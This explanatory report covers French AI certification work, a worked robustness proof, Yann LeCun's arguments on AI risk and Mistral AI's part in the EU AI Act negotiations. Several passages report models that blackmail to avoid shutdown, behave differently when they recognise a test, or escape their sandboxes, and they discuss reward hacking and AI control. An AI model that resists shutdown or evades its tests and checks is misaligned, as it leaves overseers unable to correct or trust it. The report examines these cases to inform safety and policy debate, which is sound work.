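One trial involved Air Liquide's automated system for counting gas bottles in its inventory, which made errors in rain, snow and darkness. Engineers left the counting model unchanged but edited the pictures it received, removing raindrops and snowflakes and turning night scenes into daytime ones with generative AI. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports fewer errors at night and precision above 98%. If "precision" has its technical meaning here, fewer than 2% of the objects counted as bottles were something else. Precision doesn't account for bottles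 that the system misses, and IRT SystemX gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Renault's system for inspecting the welds on vehicle frames was a harder case than counting bottles, because its mistakes could be more serious. Engineers had already shown that the system could work, but quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds. Confiance.ai's partners therefore evaluated the system's robustness, its explanations and the ways of monitoring it.

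The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that started in 2025, now maintains the programme's guidelines and tools, according to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* presents the association, which the institute co-founded, as the standard-bearer of a European "third way" for AI.

DEEL, short for Dependable and Explainable Learning, is older and closer to academic research. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* dates the idea to September 2017. Partners in Quebec joined in March 2018, which made sense because Toulouse and Montreal both build aircraft. Mathematicians and data scientists work in the same place as company engineers. ANITI, the Toulouse cluster, is one of the managing partners. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, DEEL had €30 million and 27 partners in its first phase, which ended in 2023, and produced more than 80 publications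 and eight software libraries. The second phase, which began in January 2024 and will last four years, extends the work to text and to combinations of text and images.

LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing and a member of INESIA, certifies companies' working methods. Its auditors examine how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its machine learning. They return after one year and again after two, and the company must renew the certificate after three. The scheme is voluntary, and LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* explains that the scheme sets no requirements for the AI functions themselves. A certified company can therefore still sell a bad model. According to ActuIA, the start-up Axionable received the first certificate. LNE's other clients include the construction company Colas and the bank Crédit Agricole. LNE has also carried out more than 900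 direct evaluations of AI products.

Voluntary schemes matter more because the official rules are late. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had yet to respond to public comments by September 2026, and a second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was still to come. The matching industry standard, ED-324, was planned for December 2026. A 2026 Council of the EU text amending the EU's AI Act also mentions delays in the technical standards for high-risk systems. French industry is still preparing to certify machine learning for the most critical functions.

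### How to build the evidence

The draft ED-324 arranges the engineering work in the shape of a W, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). In the first half, engineers design and validate the learned model, such as one that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. In the second half, they implement the model on the aircraft's own hardware and verify it there.

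The engineers begin with the operating domain, the conditions in which the runway detector should work. It might cover daylight approaches to 50 named airports, at a normal angle of descent and with at least five kilometres' visibility. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared domain. The engineers don't have to show that the detector can find a runway in a blizzard at night, but they must stop the crew from relying on it in those conditions.

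The training data then serves as part of the specification. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. The word "person" includes them, but it still has to be defined for a system that receives only pixels. Written definitions don't reach that level of detail, so the training images partly determine what the system should recognise. Delseny and colleagues therefore want datasets to meet the standards of a written specification, such as completeness and consistency. If every picture of a wet runway came from the same two airports, the runway detector's specification would be incomplete.

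To measure robustness, engineers add glare, blur or dirt on the lens and check whether the detector still finds the runway. They can't easily tell when they have tested enough. In ordinary software, testers can check that their tests have run every line of code, but in a neural network almost any image does that. Delseny and colleagues describe substitutes, such as measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate, but consider the choice of measure an open problem. Each test image also needs a correct answer, and supplying these for millions of images would probably require another learned system.

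The engineers must also quantify their uncertainty. If the detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 trials without a mistake suggest an error rate below about one in 1,000. Under European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

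The engineers also use a method called conformal prediction to put a margin of error on each estimate of the runway's edge. They set aside 1,000 labelled images and measure how far the detector's estimates are from the real edge. They then find the margin that would have covered 95% of those errors. If they add that margin to later estimates, the resulting range should contain the real edge about 95% of the time, provided that the new images resemble the ones they set aside.

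Once the system is in service, a monitor has to detect when the aircraft has left the operating domain. It can compare incoming images with the training images, or check for patterns of neuron activity that never occurred in training, and then hand over to a simpler program or to the pilot. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such monitors were still a research topic and not guaranteed to be reliable. A second network can act as a backup, but two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake. EASA adds that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

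To combine all this evidence, Confiance.ai adopted assurance cases, the method behind the nuclear industry's safety cases. IRT Saint Exupéry describes how engineers break a large claim, such as "the detector is safe to use on approach", into smaller claims that are easier to demonstrate. Some of these can be proved mathematically.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

A test checks one input, whereas a proof can cover every input within some distance of it. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and a score s that must stay positive:

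- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- s = h1 − 0.5 h2 + 1

At the input (1, 0.5), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1.5, so s is 0.75. If sensor noise can shift each input by up to 0.1 in either direction, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. h1 then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h2 between 1.3 and 1.7. Within these ranges, the score is lowest when h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 1.7, which gives 0.3 − 0.85 + 1 = 0.45. It is highest when h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 1.3, which gives 0.7 − 0.65 + 1 = 1.05. The score therefore stays positive for every input in the range. Testing inputs one by one could not prove this, because the range contains infinitely many of them.

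With noise of up to 0.3, h1 lies between 0 and 1.1, and h2 between 0.9 and 2.1. The bounds on the score become −0.05 and 1.65. Certification fails because the lower bound is negative, even though the true minimum is 0.2, at the input (0.8, 0.8). No input can produce the method's lower bound of −0.05, because it combines h1 = 0, which requires x1 to be no larger than x2, with h2 = 2.1, which requires x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0.8.

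Delseny and colleagues describe these methods as "sound but incomplete", meaning that everything they certify is true but they fail to certify some things that are true. In this example, the method can certify any level of noise below 0.25, although the score stays positive for any level below 0.5. Its errors are on the safe side, but a manufacturer may have to redesign a good network because of them. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser with each layer until they are useless to the engineers.

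An exact method avoids the slack by splitting the problem into cases. With noise of up to 0.3, h2 is always positive, so the cases depend only on whether x1 is larger than x2. In either case the score is a linear formula, and its minimum is 0.2. But the number of cases can double with each hidden unit, and 300 units could produce more cases than atoms in the observable universe. Solvers rule out most cases without checking them one by one, but Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that Reluplex, a well-known solver, could not handle state-of-the-art networks.

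Even an exact proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The engineers can prove that the score stays positive, but not that a positive score always means there is a runway ahead.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

A company may use the same language model to translate a poem and manage its servers. The table compares such a model with the runway detector at each step.

| Step | Runway detector | General-purpose model |
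|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Named airports, daylight, a minimum visibility | Anything a user types or an agent comes across |
| Data as specification | Labelled pictures of runways | Vast amounts of text, much of it a bad example to follow |
| Robustness | The same answer despite blur or glare | Hard to define, since one added "not" can reverse a request |
| Uncertainty | A margin around the runway's edge | Measurable for questions with known answers, unclear for open-ended tasks |
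| Formal proof | Feasible for small networks and simple properties | Nobody can write "harmless" as a formula |
| Monitoring | An alarm for unfamiliar images, after which the pilot takes over | Possible, but an agent may act faster than people can follow |

The American aviation authority has worked on a short list of properties that any certifiable product should have. One, according to Delseny and colleagues, is that any part of the product not needed for its intended function must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Nearly everything a general-purpose model can do is unnecessary for any particular job; a model that answers questions about train tickets, for example, may also be able to write malware.

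There is still a good case that certification is AI safety and is relevant to alignment. Delseny and colleagues ask how engineers can find behaviours that a system picked up in training and that nobody specified. They also want to remove loopholes that a system might learn, which safety researchers would recognise as reward hacking. Assurance cases have already spread from certification to AI safety. In 2024, the British AI safety institute helped publish a template for an assurance case arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks.

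Ways of dividing responsibility carry over more easily than proofs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to decide who oversees the gravest risks from their models, who owns those risks, who helps manage and monitor them, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Zietsman would also apply aviation's standards to the written instructions that companies give AI agents, which would have to specify how someone will check the agent's work and when the instructions expire. This seems worth doing, but it helps only if the agent follows its instructions.

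Some leading safety researchers also want proofs. In 2024 a group including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system will meet the specification. French expertise in verification would be valuable for this. But the problem of defining a pedestrian would recur on a far larger scale, because the specification would have to define both what a person is and what counts as harm to one.

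The argument against counting certification as AI safety is that it mostly deals with components that fail, while alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal effectively. A runway detector can mistake a road for a runway, but it can't make plans or recognise a test. Testing provides much weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's 2025 stress tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. The comparison relies on what the model wrote about its situation, but it suggests that testing alone may not be enough to certify such a model.

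The scope of the French programmes also limits what they can contribute. Delseny and colleagues considered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Confiance.ai left large language models to future projects, a reasonable choice for a programme that started in 2021 with aircraft and car makers as its main customers. When its partners presented their methods in March 2024, the national AI coordinator, Guillaume Avrin, cited growing public concern about "highly advanced AI models", which those methods did not yet cover. The scope has since widened. DEEL now works on text, and EASA's June 2026 concept paper covers reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human intervention.

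Certification may explain part of the distance between France and the AI safety community. A young engineer in Toulouse who wants to make AI safe can join a well-funded project, work with people from Airbus and build a career there without hearing much about alignment or having to reject the community's arguments.

The most useful idea to borrow for general-purpose models may be to certify the checks around a model instead of the model itself. Delseny and colleagues describe designs in which a conventional program guarantees safety while a learned one improves performance. EASA similarly suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Safety researchers study a similar arrangement, called "AI control", but they also assume that the model may be trying to get past the checks. This approach works best when checking the work is much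 easier than doing it. A simple program can check a proposed flight plan against the rules on fuel and altitude in seconds, but a person may take weeks to review 10,000 lines of software that an agent wrote overnight. If a company uses a second model for the review, it needs a reason to trust that model too.

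## How far did Yann LeCun shape French opinion on AI risk?

Yann LeCun is the best-known French AI scientist and one of the world's most prominent people to dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI. He studied in Paris, left for North America after his doctorate in 1987 and pioneered convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition. By the late 1990s his system was reading between 10% and 20% of American cheques. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. French officials and journalists have listened to LeCun for a decade, but many of them might have held the same views without him.

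### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun's oldest argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The Collège de France, a Paris institution where he lectured, included an essay by him in its 2016 press pack, *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle*. In it, he traces people's violence and greed for resources to instincts that evolved for survival, and argues that intelligent machines would lack these instincts unless their designers built them in. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American in 2019. Their article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, compares intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to.

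The main reply is that a machine could seek power as a means to something else. In a debate with LeCun on Facebook that year, Stuart Russell argued that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that this reason would disappear once the coffee arrived, and that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards. Hinton still makes Russell's point. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and might derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people.

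Safety researchers accept that intelligence and goals are separate, which is why they fear that a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal. They disagree with LeCun about whether designers will reliably choose safe goals. Anthropic's 2025 stress tests are some evidence against his position, because some models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown although nobody had built in a survival instinct. The models may have learned this behaviour from human writing, which is full of people who want to survive. The tests were artificial and provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

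LeCun's 2016 essay is less dismissive of AI risk than his later reputation suggests. He called a Terminator scenario "immensément improbable", but he also expected intelligent machines to have fears and moral values one day, and wrote that people would then have to align those values with human ones. He thought this could wait a few decades because machines would not be autonomous until then, and a car's computer would only drive the car. But only ten years later, companies were giving AI agents a great deal of autonomy, so by his own reasoning alignment needs attention earlier than he expected.

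### Jet engines and guardrails

LeCun also argues that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he returned to the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if the right safety standards are in place. He also said that no AI with superhuman powers could appear suddenly, because progress comes step by step in many fields.

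Engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. This method doesn't work for an accident that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. AI models, unlike jet engines, can also behave differently when they detect a test. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, AI's early failures should be small enough to learn from, and the breach at Hugging Face could be one of them. But aviation also became safe under authorities that can ground an aircraft, so the comparison supports stricter regulation than AI companies face today.

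*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), which LeCun presented at Harvard, proposes a different kind of system as his own approach to safe AI. The system would have a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a set of objectives that score those results. Some objectives describe the task, while others act as guardrails. Before acting, the system would search for the plan with the best total score. A kitchen robot carrying a knife would reject the shortest route if its world model predicted that the blade would pass close to a child.

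A language model has no such component, so its developers can only train it to make bad answers less likely. LeCun's design would be a real improvement in that respect. But the guardrail fails if the robot doesn't recognise a crawling toddler as a child. French certification engineers had the same difficulty in defining a pedestrian. A good planner also searches for high-scoring plans, including any that exploit a gap in the guardrails. LeCun's design resembles one that Bengio and Russell's group proposed in 2024, so he is closer to some safety researchers on how to build AI than on how dangerous it is.

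### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun believes language models will never reach human-level intelligence, partly because they learn from text. According to PPC Land, he estimated in slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University that a four-year-old has taken in 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, compared with 90 trillion bytes of training text for a language model. The comparison is rough, since much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. In a debate that The Decoder reports, the Google physicist Adam Brown replied that simple training rules can produce complex abilities, as evolution did.

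LeCun's better-known argument is that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the ones before it. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 0.01, that probability is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Better training can lower *e*, but halving it only doubles the length at which the model becomes unreliable. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

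The algebra is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the assumption about recovery matters most.

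If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a 10% chance of recovering at each token after that, in the long run it will be on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, however long the answer is. Alternatively, a program could check every 100 tokens and return faulty passages to the model to be rewritten, allowing up to ten attempts at each. Each attempt has a 37% chance of success, so all ten fail only about 1% of the time.

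| How errors behave when *e* = 0.01 | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model never recovers | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| The model has a 10% chance of recovering at each token | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A perfect checker reviews every 100 tokens, with up to ten attempts | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, an answer counts as correct if the model is on track at the end, even if it made mistakes on the way. The last row is realistic for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but much less so for a legal opinion.

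The other two assumptions also fail, though not always in the models' favour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as they were given words from the list. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate rose as the task went on, and rose further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, so earlier mistakes were causing new ones. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, managed more than 2,100 steps.

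Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only 5% to 10% of tokens matter much for whether an answer is right. If 10% of tokens can spoil an answer, each with a probability of 0.01, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.37, compared with 0.00004 if every token could spoil it. But the probability still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that important decisions become rarer as a text gets longer, and they acknowledge that they haven't fitted their model to data.

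The best defence of LeCun's argument appears in a forum debate, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. A model trained only to imitate human texts gets few examples of the kinds of mistakes it makes, or of how to recover from them. In a chess game, it may write that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, then continue from that imaginary position. One participant got GPT-4 about 30 moves into a game before it suggested illegal moves. The criticism was fair for early chatbots, but companies now also train models on their own attempts and reward the successful ones, which teaches models to recover. These models still write one token at a time, so the improvement didn't require the redesign LeCun had in mind.

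By 2026 the formula was hard to reconcile with what models could do. The British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step network attack. If each step had taken just 100 tokens, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at every token, the probability of success would have been about one in 90 trillion. LeCun could answer that the true error rate is far lower, but the formula also assumes that errors can't be corrected, whereas an agent can detect a failed step and try another. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Both fields require long chains of correct steps, and models working in them can often get automatic feedback on their errors.

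Errors still accumulate where nothing checks them. *LEAD* (2026) concludes that larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but that size alone doesn't stop mistakes from compounding. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a comparison in which a weak model answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7%. If neither model changed correct answers to wrong ones, about 25% and 5% of their answers were still wrong. The stronger model was much more reliable, but its remaining mistakes were harder for it to find.

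Unreliable systems can also be dangerous, since an agent that attempts ten break-ins does harm even if only one succeeds. If language models turn out to be a dead end, the risk of losing control would still arise, but later, with the more capable systems that LeCun is trying to build.

### Secrecy as the greater danger

In 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that concentrated power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He argued that if people get most of their information from AI assistants, a few companies could decide what the world reads. He therefore opposes withholding AI research or models for security reasons. Meta released the weights of its Llama models while he was its chief AI scientist.

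The usual reply is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and that its developer can't recall it. Which danger is greater depends on what the model can do. There is good reason to keep a model's weights private if it can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, but little if it explains the process no better than a textbook. LeCun's ranking of the two dangers thus relies on his view that current models aren't very capable.

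### AMI Labs and the *Fortune* interview

LeCun told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). It has offices in New York, but Constantin (2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*) describes it as LeCun's Paris company.

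LeCun therefore has a financial interest in what people think of language models. In June 2026 he warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed out that he was selling an alternative to language models. This interest is a reason to check his claims about rivals, but it can't explain the origin of his views on risk, most of which he had published years earlier.

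In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, nor about that summer's rogue agents. In his view, the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also just pointed to poor cybersecurity, but as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

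The claim that the agents followed their instructions is less reassuring than LeCun suggests, because an agent can do harm while following instructions, as Russell's coffee robot does. LeCun's "zero concerns" also seem to conflict with his statement in a seminar a year earlier that language models "are not controllable". He could argue that an uncontrollable system is harmless if it is weak and well contained, but OpenAI's agents were neither.

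LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said its followers in AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make bad decisions. He said Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "deluded" and more attached to the movement than he admits. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Anthropic does have some ties to the movement, as its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Such ties show how closely people in this network know each other, but they are not evidence that the warnings are wrong.

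LeCun also thinks such warnings frighten the public and are terrible marketing for the industry. He had made a similar complaint in May about executives who predict mass unemployment, saying that their warnings were making high school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

### LeCun's French audience

LeCun has lived in the United States for most of his career, but he has had unusually good access to French institutions. In 2016 he held the Collège de France's annual chair in computer science, which the Collège had created with Inria. He gave an inaugural lecture and eight others, all free to attend and available online. The press pack quoted him saying that machines have no reason to share human desires and drives. Journalists received it just as deep learning was becoming news, so many may have learned about the technology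 and read his reassurance at the same time.

LeCun also had direct contact with government. Villani's team interviewed him for its 2018 report, and he later sat on the AI Commission. At FAIR, he ran the laboratory that trained two of Mistral's three founders. These people certainly knew his views. It is harder to establish whether he changed their minds, because a government that already doubts warnings of extinction will naturally invite a famous scientist who doubts them too.

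French media also report what he says abroad. The programmers' site Developpez.com covered the *Fortune* interview in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. Its summary contrasts LeCun's "engineering optimism" with Amodei's "alarmist" approach. In this case, at least, a French outlet adopted something close to LeCun's own description of the dispute.

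### Influence or agreement?

LeCun could have influenced the French members of parliament de Ganay and Gillot, who dismissed fears of imminent superintelligence in 2017, a year after he reassured his French audience. But the Obama White House had also set such fears aside by then, and the two could easily have done the same without him.

Similar arguments were common elsewhere. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought fears of an AI takeover projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026), Ng, an American computer scientist, dismissed warnings of extinction at a US Senate forum in 2023 and again in September 2026. Michael Jordan also formed his views in America.

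Some French scepticism about AI predates LeCun's fame and conflicts with his views. In 1984 a Paris publisher brought out a translation of the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI, with "myths and limits" in its title. Giuseppe Longo was criticising comparisons between computers and minds by the early 2000s. Such sceptics doubt that machines can think as people do, whereas LeCun expects human-level machines and has raised a billion dollars to work towards them. In 2023 the ethics committee CNPEN called artificial general intelligence "unattainable", a position LeCun rejects.

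French policymakers also ignored the part of LeCun's 2016 essay that might have brought them closer to the AI safety community. The essay implied that a way of aligning machines' values would be needed within a few decades, and the research ministry could have funded a little early work on it for that reason. The main research programmes of the following years did not set aside funding for this.

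LeCun has taught in New York since 2003 and constantly argues with American safety researchers, yet their community has still grown in the United States. His opinions alone are therefore unlikely to have kept France at a distance from AI safety. They probably carried more weight in France, which had no equally famous AI scientist who took the other side. When Hinton and Bengio began warning of extinction in 2023, a French minister or editor who doubted them could cite a compatriot who had shared the Turing Award with them. LeCun most likely made existing French skepticism more respectable and gave it better technical arguments.

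## How did backing Mistral AI affect the French position on risk?

Mistral AI probably made the French government much more determined to resist regulation, but did little to change what officials believed about catastrophic risk. Officials were already dismissing fears of superintelligence six years before Mistral was founded in 2023, when France had no company that stood to lose from rules based on those fears. Less than seven months after the founding, the government was fighting to keep binding duties for models like Mistral's out of a European law.

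### From start-up to national champion

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 with about 15 other people, mostly researchers. In May 2026 Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology that the founders had seen an oligopoly forming and wanted to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). They began by giving away a model that anyone could modify and run, which he described as a technique for displacing established companies.

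Foreign investors have led all of Mistral's main funding rounds.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105m | Lightspeed (US) | €240m |
| December 2023 | €385m | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | €2bn |
| June 2024 | €600m | General Catalyst (US) | €6bn |
| September 2025 | €1.7bn | ASML (Netherlands) | €12bn |
| September 2026 | €3bn | Samsung (South Korea), with the Scaleup Europe Fund | over €21bn |

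Bpifrance, the public investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round, when the company had no product. But the state has helped Mistral more as a customer and promoter than as an investor. In February 2025 President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's customers included the state's digital directorate, the employment agency and the armed forces ministry. He estimated from memory that public bodies provided about 20% of its software revenue, half of it from France. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that in June 2026 the government barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model.

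That month the government also announced a €655 million investment in AI. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026) called the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions Americans were spending, and said that Mistral alone embodied the hopes and limits of European digital sovereignty. By then Mistral had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year.

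The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's September 2026 funding round, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, so it now has a financial interest in a company it supervises.

Mensch still presents Mistral as a competitor at the frontier. In October 2026 he said it would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reported his warning that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier models. Others are less sure what kind of company Mistral is, since much of its business is building custom tools for large firms. Dotan, Weber and colleagues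 (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, wrote that it "can’t shake its identity crisis".

### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. It would have placed strict duties on a company that sold software for choosing job applicants, but almost none on one that only built a language model. The release of ChatGPT made this look like a gap. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and register their models in a public database.

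Two weeks later, more than 150 European executives signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Its organisers included Cédric O, the French digital minister until May 2022, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture capital firm had invested in Mistral. O was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder. French newspapers later reported that he had paid €176 for shares worth about €23 million by December 2023. France's transparency authority had told him not to lobby his former government colleagues for three years, and he said he had complied.

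In October, negotiators for Parliament and the member states seemed close to agreeing on two tiers of rules, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. At a meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for these models, and Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early.

About a week later, the three governments proposed an alternative in a joint paper, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results. Nobody would face penalties at first, though governments could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The governments argued that the risks came from applications of AI, not from the technology itself.

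Mensch was making the same case in public. He wrote that governments ban malware rather than regulate C, the programming language people can use to write it. But unlike C, a language model may have learned a great deal about how to break into a network. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model also can't inspect the training data or repeat the training, so if only that company has duties, it is responsible for faults it has no means of finding.

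After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the two tiers. Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out for changes until member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

Article 53 of the final law requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most open models are exempt from the first two duties. Under Article 55, developers of the few models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the duty to reduce risks is part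 of the law, while the code of practice that shows companies how to comply is voluntary. France therefore kept its codes, but the law also imposed binding duties.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), all the frontier models of mid-2025 were above this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Mistral's only released model during the November dispute had about 7 billion parameters. Training it on 8 trillion tokens, a generous guess, would have taken about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, had 123 billion parameters and would have crossed the threshold at around 13.6 trillion tokens, which the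 research group Epoch AI estimates it did.

The heavier duties thus threatened the models Mistral planned to build but not those it was selling in 2023. The negotiators had also not yet fixed the threshold, so a company with about 20 employees had some reason to fear a low one.

### Did Mistral change the government's mind?

The best evidence that backing Mistral affected the French position is a comparison with 2022, when France chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate. That May, while O was still minister, French officials circulated a text with duties for developers of general-purpose AI that others might use for high-risk purposes. Eighteen months later, when Mistral existed and O was advising it, France opposed binding duties of this kind. The comparison is imperfect because the country in the chair is supposed to broker compromises, so its drafts don't always reflect its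 own position.

The government had also received French advice in favour of stricter rules, in the CNPEN opinion that its digital minister had requested, but it took the position that suited Mistral.

But French politicians had wanted few constraints and strong European companies long before Mistral was founded, as the parliamentary report of 2017 shows. Support for Mistral also doesn't easily explain why Germany and Italy signed the joint paper. Germany had its own language-model company, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no comparable company to protect.

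The most plausible account is that Mistral turned a general preference into a specific demand. Without Mistral, France would still have disliked Parliament's text but would probably have accepted the October compromise, as most member states were ready to do. Officials who thought extinction was a fantasy already saw little reason to accept costs to prevent it, and now they could name a company that would bear those costs.

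The argument from European independence soon became harder to make. In February 2024, weeks after France dropped its objections, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which put €15 million into the company. Mistral also released its best model without making the weights public. Several members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that strict rules would hurt an independent champion of open AI. Microsoft's investment was small, however, and Mensch told the inquiry in 2026 that American venture capital firms held less than 30% of Mistral.

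### Distraction, fear and negligence

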